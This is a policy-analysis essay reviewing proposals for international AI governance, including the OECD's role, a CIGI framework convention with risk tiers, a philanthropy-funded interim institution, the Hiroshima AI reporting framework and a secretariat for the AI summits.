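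They concluded that a central body could be better than fragmentation if it were well designed, but worse if it were badly designed, because countries might be stuck with it. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to track whether the various institutions contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. The OECD's Policy Observatory or the board that coordinates UN agencies could regularly review the results. This would be monitoring of institutions rather than of states or companies. The OECD has much of the data needed, but it would be reviewing a system in which it competes for work.

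The OECD may already be more than just one of many hubs. By 2021, much of the work on AI governance centered on it, although it had no power to regulate. Its influence came from its expertise and from writing texts that others, including the G20 and GPAI, could reuse. Since then, the EU has passed a binding law, the Council of Europe has adopted a treaty, several countries have set up institutes to test AI models, and the UN has created its own bodies. The OECD is still central to work on definitions and principles, but much less central to testing or binding law.

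Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, also preferred a regime complex to a central body, but thought the existing one weak. Its members mostly work separately, and their shared principles can hide deep disagreement. Every G20 country supports fairness in AI, for instance. Roberts and colleagues linked this principle to bans on facial recognition in the EU, but said that China permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity.

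Their remedy starts with authoritative expert advice that could help institutions work towards common goals. They would have liked a UN body to provide it but doubted that one was feasible, so they proposed that the OECD advise on AI's economic and social effects as a "stopgap". It could rank countries by AI's economic impact, develop indicators of good governance and recommend ways to reduce particular risks. The UN has since appointed its scientific panel, which weakens the case for a stopgap, although the panel, unlike the OECD, avoids prescribing policy.

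Roberts and colleagues saw that some countries might ignore advice from a mainly European organisation, so they suggested that the G20 could commission specific projects from the OECD, as it had done on international tax. Tax has since become a less encouraging precedent, because other countries still wanted a forum where they all had a seat, despite the G20's mandate. Camelli and de Mooij cite the tension between the OECD and G20's tax work and a separate UN tax convention as an example of the problems parallel processes can cause.

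### Who enforces the rules?

The most serious objection to a network is that it may leave nobody responsible for enforcement. A company might again skip its safety tests, this time after promising to run them. The G7 may have written the promise, the OECD may have published the company's account of its safety work, and ISO/IEC may have described how to run the test. All three would have done their jobs, but none would have a duty to act against the company.

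Supporters of the network recognise the problem. Klein and Patrick, at the Carnegie Endowment, warn that without a central coordinator it is harder to hold governments accountable. Roberts and colleagues warn that participants may shirk their responsibilities or break their promises, as some governments and companies have done on climate change. They also report that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice, and that the others faced no consequences.

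One answer is to leave enforcement to national governments. Kerry and colleagues expect much of the response to AI's risks to be national, and the EU can already fine companies that break its AI Act. International forums would then only need to keep national rules compatible. This works if the relevant government has the power and the will to act, but it offers little protection to people in other countries if a company's home government doesn't want to slow the company down.

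Klein and Patrick go further, suggesting that the G7 could set up a body to assess how countries apply its code of conduct, and that governments could rate each other's AI rules, as they do through FATF for money laundering. They think self-reporting and peer review might be feasible even among countries with different political systems. The OECD has experience with peer review, but they do not propose it for this role. They suggest that the ITU keep a register of national AI laws, although the OECD already runs a large database of AI policies. A network can therefore include enforcement, but governments would first have to assign it to a particular institution. Rival groups such as BRICS might also set up their own ratings and deepen the split.

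### A map of the network and a role for the UN

More recent work from Brookings is meant to make the network easier to use. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft system that sorts laws, principles, standards and other instruments into layers, from abstract to practical. The number of layers grew from 8 in 2020 to 15 in 2025. The system also identifies "anchors", the texts on which others build, and "hooks", which connect a new instrument to an existing one.

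Tanner and colleagues report that participants who discussed the system at an April 2026 meeting saw the OECD AI Principles and definition as among the closest things to a universal reference point. Participants also thought a good map of the frameworks could show a company that by following one it had largely met the requirements of others. This would help small organisations most, since they have the fewest staff to compare overlapping rules. One idea was to combine the OECD's policy database, its catalogue of technical tools and its collection of company reports.

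The OECD's role would be to organize information for the network. The evidence for the idea is modest, because the remarks are anonymous and Kerry, Renda and Wyckoff all helped write the account. A map would also do little about enforcement. Participants acknowledged that voluntary frameworks depend on companies continuing to disclose information, and the map would lack information from any company that stopped.

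Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, accept that the OECD and G7 can move faster, but they count 118 countries outside existing international AI initiatives. They want the UN to lead because every state belongs to it. They would keep GPAI, the standards organisations and other existing bodies, and use the Global Dialogue to clarify which of them should lead on what. The Secretary-General would prepare options for coordinating them, such as a council or an observatory. The OECD could continue much of its present work under this plan, but within a political framework agreed by all UN members.

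Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a negotiated "roadmap" within two years, with six annexes on subjects from model testing to access to computing power. But they also describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum, and its first session ended with a summary by the co-chairs. Governments would have to change the Dialogue's purpose before it could direct the OECD or any other body.

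## CIGI and Oxford: a treaty, an interim body, company reporting and a summit secretariat

A network of forums can leave nobody responsible for acting against a company that breaks its promises, but a treaty could give that job to a particular body. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty in which the OECD has no part. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published that paper and a plan for an interim institution. Its researchers have also suggested ways to strengthen the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework.

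### A treaty in stages

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, establishes bodies and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992, which governments later supplemented with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose this form because governments could agree on the aims quickly, negotiate the most urgent protocols next and leave the more contentious ones until later.

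Their convention's objective is "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. Governments would share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future, including whether to build systems far more capable than people. The convention would start with a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that had joined. Later protocols would set up most other institutions, so that arguments about those institutions did not delay the treaty.

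Cass-Beggs and colleagues welcomed the work of the UN, the G7, the OECD and others, but thought it would be insufficient if AI advanced rapidly. They argued that nobody had arranged to spread the benefits on the scale that might become possible, and that there were no consistent safety standards for developers everywhere or capacity to monitor and enforce them. They also objected that a few people in a handful of companies were making decisions that could affect everyone. The UN has since created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, but neither can enforce a standard.

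The first protocol would deal with catastrophic harm from people misusing AI or losing control of it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues gave it priority because the harm could be enormous and might be possible within a few years, and because all states have an interest in preventing it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common international restrictions |
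| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

How much risk to accept is a political question that other industries already answer. Nuclear plants, for instance, must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Measuring the risk is a scientific question, and the methods for AI are still immature. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. This would encourage developers to improve the science, since better evidence might move a system into a lower tier. It would also matter a great deal which estimates count as reasonable, because a company could lose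 control of its model on the basis of a single pessimistic one.

Five institutions would run the system. A Council of governments would set the thresholds and decide on penalties, with advice from a scientific Commission. An Agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that issue licences, and monitor both states and companies. A Laboratory would develop the tier-three systems, and an Adjudicator would settle disputes. A company that skipped its safety tests could lose its licence, and a government that ignored the violation would be breaking the treaty.

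The OECD appears in the proposal only among existing efforts and as the G7's partner in monitoring the group's voluntary code. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say the five institutions could be new or adapted from existing ones, which doesn't rule out adapting the OECD. The OECD could supply evidence to the Commission. Its process for judging whether certification schemes match its due diligence guidance also loosely resembles the Agency's accreditation work.

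The OECD would fit best at the beginning, because the proposal allows a core group of states to adopt the protocol first. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the protocol to apply to every country eventually, since a dangerous system could come from any country left out.

### The wait for protocols

Villalobos and Maas, who wrote the 2023 survey of AI institutions, later examined this type of treaty in more detail in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They concluded that a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI, but that it could easily prove ineffective.

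The convention's main attraction is that states can join while they still disagree about the details. Villalobos and Maas thought that two rival treaties might otherwise emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, while China might lead a group of poorer countries that wanted stronger duties to share the benefits. A single convention could include general commitments on both safety and benefit-sharing. Working in stages also suits a technology whose capabilities are hard to predict, because states find it very difficult to amend a detailed treaty once they have signed it.

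However, the details may take a long time to arrive. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was the fastest, taking effect four months after its parent convention. In the meantime, governments may treat the vague minimum as all they have to do. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be difficult too.

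Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention, with detailed rules wherever states already agree and a list of protocols to negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Countries that complied might get better access to markets or to the benefits of AI. An existing or new institution would check compliance from the start, though they do not say which. They mention the OECD AI Principles as a landmark but non-binding text.

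The hybrid depends on how much states really agree on. Villalobos and Maas suggest that a convention could ban some highly advanced systems, such as those that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. They cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as evidence of common ground. Voting for those words is much easier than banning a particular kind of system, and the American government has since rejected global regulation of AI altogether. Adding detailed rules to the first treaty would also slow its negotiation, so it would lose some of its advantage over an ordinary treaty.

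A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened it for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas consider it significant but too limited, because it makes exceptions for private companies and national security and pays less attention to the risks of the most advanced models.

### An interim institution paid for by philanthropists

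In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) proposed that one or more philanthropists give tens of millions of dollars to set up an institution immediately, without waiting for governments to negotiate. It would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years and then become part of the UN, if the UN agreed.

Harris and Deb base their case on two weaknesses of national governments. Legislatures move more slowly than the technology, and the US Congress, which has the most power over the industry, is slow by design. Companies can also threaten to leave a country that regulates them. In 2023, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might withdraw from Europe over the AI Act, but soon took it back. Harris and Deb concluded that governments need to regulate together, and that the UN's plan to have a full AI office by the end of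 2025 was too slow.

The institution's first job would be to help any government or legislature that was writing AI rules, with lawyers, engineers and translators. The aim would be to make national laws compatible from the beginning. The staff would also:

- design and test a global system for licensing and registering AI, ready for countries to adopt;
- build tools to detect harms such as disinformation campaigns and sexual images made without consent;
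- bring standards bodies together on problems such as watermarks that identify AI-generated content;
- support research in the public interest and give researchers access to computing power.

Much of this overlaps with the work of existing bodies, including the OECD, but Harris and Deb wrote that there was "no intergovernmental body that plays a role in AI governance". This is hard to reconcile with the OECD AI Principles, which governments had adopted five years earlier, or with GPAI. Harris and Deb said that the institution should work alongside UNESCO's agreement on AI ethics and the Hiroshima process, but they used the OECD only for its definition of AI. They may have meant that no intergovernmental body regulated AI, which would be more defensible, but the institution they proposed could not regulate AI either.

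Nobody would have elected or appointed the funders, yet helping to write laws is close to exercising public power, and a donor who pays for that help may influence what the laws contain. Harris and Deb recognised this problem. They wrote that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical", called for checks on funders, and put "interim" in the name because the institution would eventually need a democratic mandate. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

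Their precedents only partly answer the objection. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, and the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, second only to the United States. Both donors supported organisations that already belonged to governments, and UN officials help to decide how Turner's foundation spends its contributions. The interim institution would start with no member states. Harris and Deb suggested studying the UN's arrangement with Turner's foundation but did not say who would choose the institution's leaders or who could overrule them.

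The OECD has a public mandate from its members, which a foundation would lack, but it has to wait for their consent. A foundation could have hired the experts within months.

### How the OECD monitors companies

The treaty's Agency and the interim institution are only proposals, but the Hiroshima reporting framework has been running since February 2025, so it is the best available test of how well the OECD can monitor AI companies.

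The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on their systems. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how far companies adopt the code, while keeping it voluntary, and the OECD responded with a questionnaire. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of responses for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit.

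The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions on seven subjects: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, company governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Companies could answer at any length, about one model or the whole organisation. The OECD published the first 19 reports in May 2025 and had 24 by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and eighteen were from large enterprises. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

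To take part in that round, an organisation had to be in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or adhered to the OECD AI Principles. This excluded Chinese developers, as well as companies in at least ten countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations that commit to the code and complete a report appear on the OECD's website under the Hiroshima brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

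The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted against its own report, which is a mild sanction. The staff do not investigate, so a journalist, regulator or employee would probably have to discover the problem first.

Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify, partly because many of the questions asked whether a company did something without asking how. Companies described their safety tests but seldom gave results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some developers of the largest models relied heavily on policy documents they had already published.

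These weaknesses do not prove that the OECD cannot monitor more strictly. The G7 asked it to monitor a voluntary code, and companies could have refused to answer harder questions. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report. University of Tokyo researchers, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed 11 participants and found objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

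### What changed in 2026, and what critics want

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 at a G7 event in Paris. The new questionnaire is simpler and has different questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, a preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next review and has since begun to publish its analysis, including *Governing agentic AI*, an article on how organisations manage AI agents.

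The OECD had good reason to simplify the form, because small firms had struggled with it. But wider participation and closer monitoring are different goals. Fifty short reports from companies that use AI may spread good habits without revealing more about the few developers whose models pose the greatest risks.

CIGI researchers had asked for a different kind of change. Before the G7 summit in Canada, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, pointed out that a company could give wrong answers, or describe poor safety practices, and still appear under the Hiroshima brand. They made two proposals:

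- **Compulsory reports:** Governments would require AI companies in their countries to report, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. A country could also set up its own compulsory system, provided it was compatible.
- **A review council:** The G7 would create a council of people from different sectors to assess the reports, identify the best practices and recommend changes to the code, the questionnaire and national policies.

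Bogen and colleagues suggested milder improvements, such as examples of good answers, more figures, and a statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. They also proposed that governments consider the reports when awarding contracts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one author of the review had joined Amazon by the time it was published. The review nevertheless acknowledges that the reports prove little.

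Both of da Mota and colleagues' proposals would place the stronger powers outside the OECD. National governments would compel companies to report, the new council would judge the reports, and the OECD could continue to collect and publish them. Reporting is still voluntary, and under the rules for the version 2.0 pilot, the substance of the reports went unchecked.

The argument for starting with voluntary reports is partly political. Da Mota and colleagues thought that no other transparency scheme had comparable support from states and companies, especially the United States and its leading developers. A compulsory scheme might have lost that support. The reports can also be useful in themselves. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can help a company see gaps in its procedures and decide who is responsible for what, and that business customers can use the reports to compare suppliers.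 If governments later make reporting compulsory, the questions and publishing system will already exist.

This argument is convincing only if a second step follows. Companies with weak practices have little reason to support questions that would expose them, and they may be content indefinitely with a brand they can earn by giving general answers. The first revision made reporting easier, which should bring in more companies, but it did not add independent checks.

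### A secretariat for the AI summits

Companies have also made promises at the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. At Seoul in 2024, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed safety commitments, but the summit series had no permanent staff to follow them up. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) considers how to provide such staff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, led the work. The paper's 30 authors included Cass-Beggs and researchers from China and Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

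Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to focus on advanced AI, with a core group of leading countries and a separate track open to other countries. They compared three ways of supporting the summits.

| Option | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host country does most of the work | Cheap and flexible | Knowledge may disappear between summits | G7, G20 |
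| Small continuing team | A core team stays on, while each host still shapes the agenda | Some continuity at modest cost | Needs regular funding | The OECD's support for the G20 |
| Formal secretariat | Permanent, independent staff, often at an international organisation | Strongest continuity | Expensive, and states may distrust the organisation | The OECD for GPAI, the UN Secretariat |

Velasco and colleagues recommended the small continuing team. It could combine a few permanent staff with others the host appoints, and grow if the summits grew. They feared that a full secretariat would make the series too rigid. Leaders had taken a personal interest in the early summits partly because each host could shape its own, and the commitments depended on that interest.

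Their example of this option is the OECD's work for the G20, which they call "controversial" without explaining why. Their footnote cites only a 2011 law journal article by Wouters and Van Kerckhoven on the growing closeness between the two organisations. A likely reason is that OECD staff prepare analysis for some G20 countries that are not OECD members and have no vote on how it is run. The OECD's tax work for the G20 ran into a similar problem. The OECD is also only a loose example, since it gives the G20 expert support but does not organise its summits.

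Velasco and colleagues warn that the choice of organisation for a formal secretariat could damage trust, and give China's absence from the OECD as their example. Of the 15 countries they suggest for the core group, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are outside the OECD.

One way around this may be to follow FATF, which has an independent secretariat at the OECD. A summit team could work the same way if the core group controlled its budget, appointments and programme. The OECD would provide offices and administrative support but have no authority over the summits.

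The summit series still does not appear to have a permanent secretariat. India hosted the fourth summit in 2026 (Brookings, 2026). Each new host decides how much attention to give to the promises made at the previous summit.
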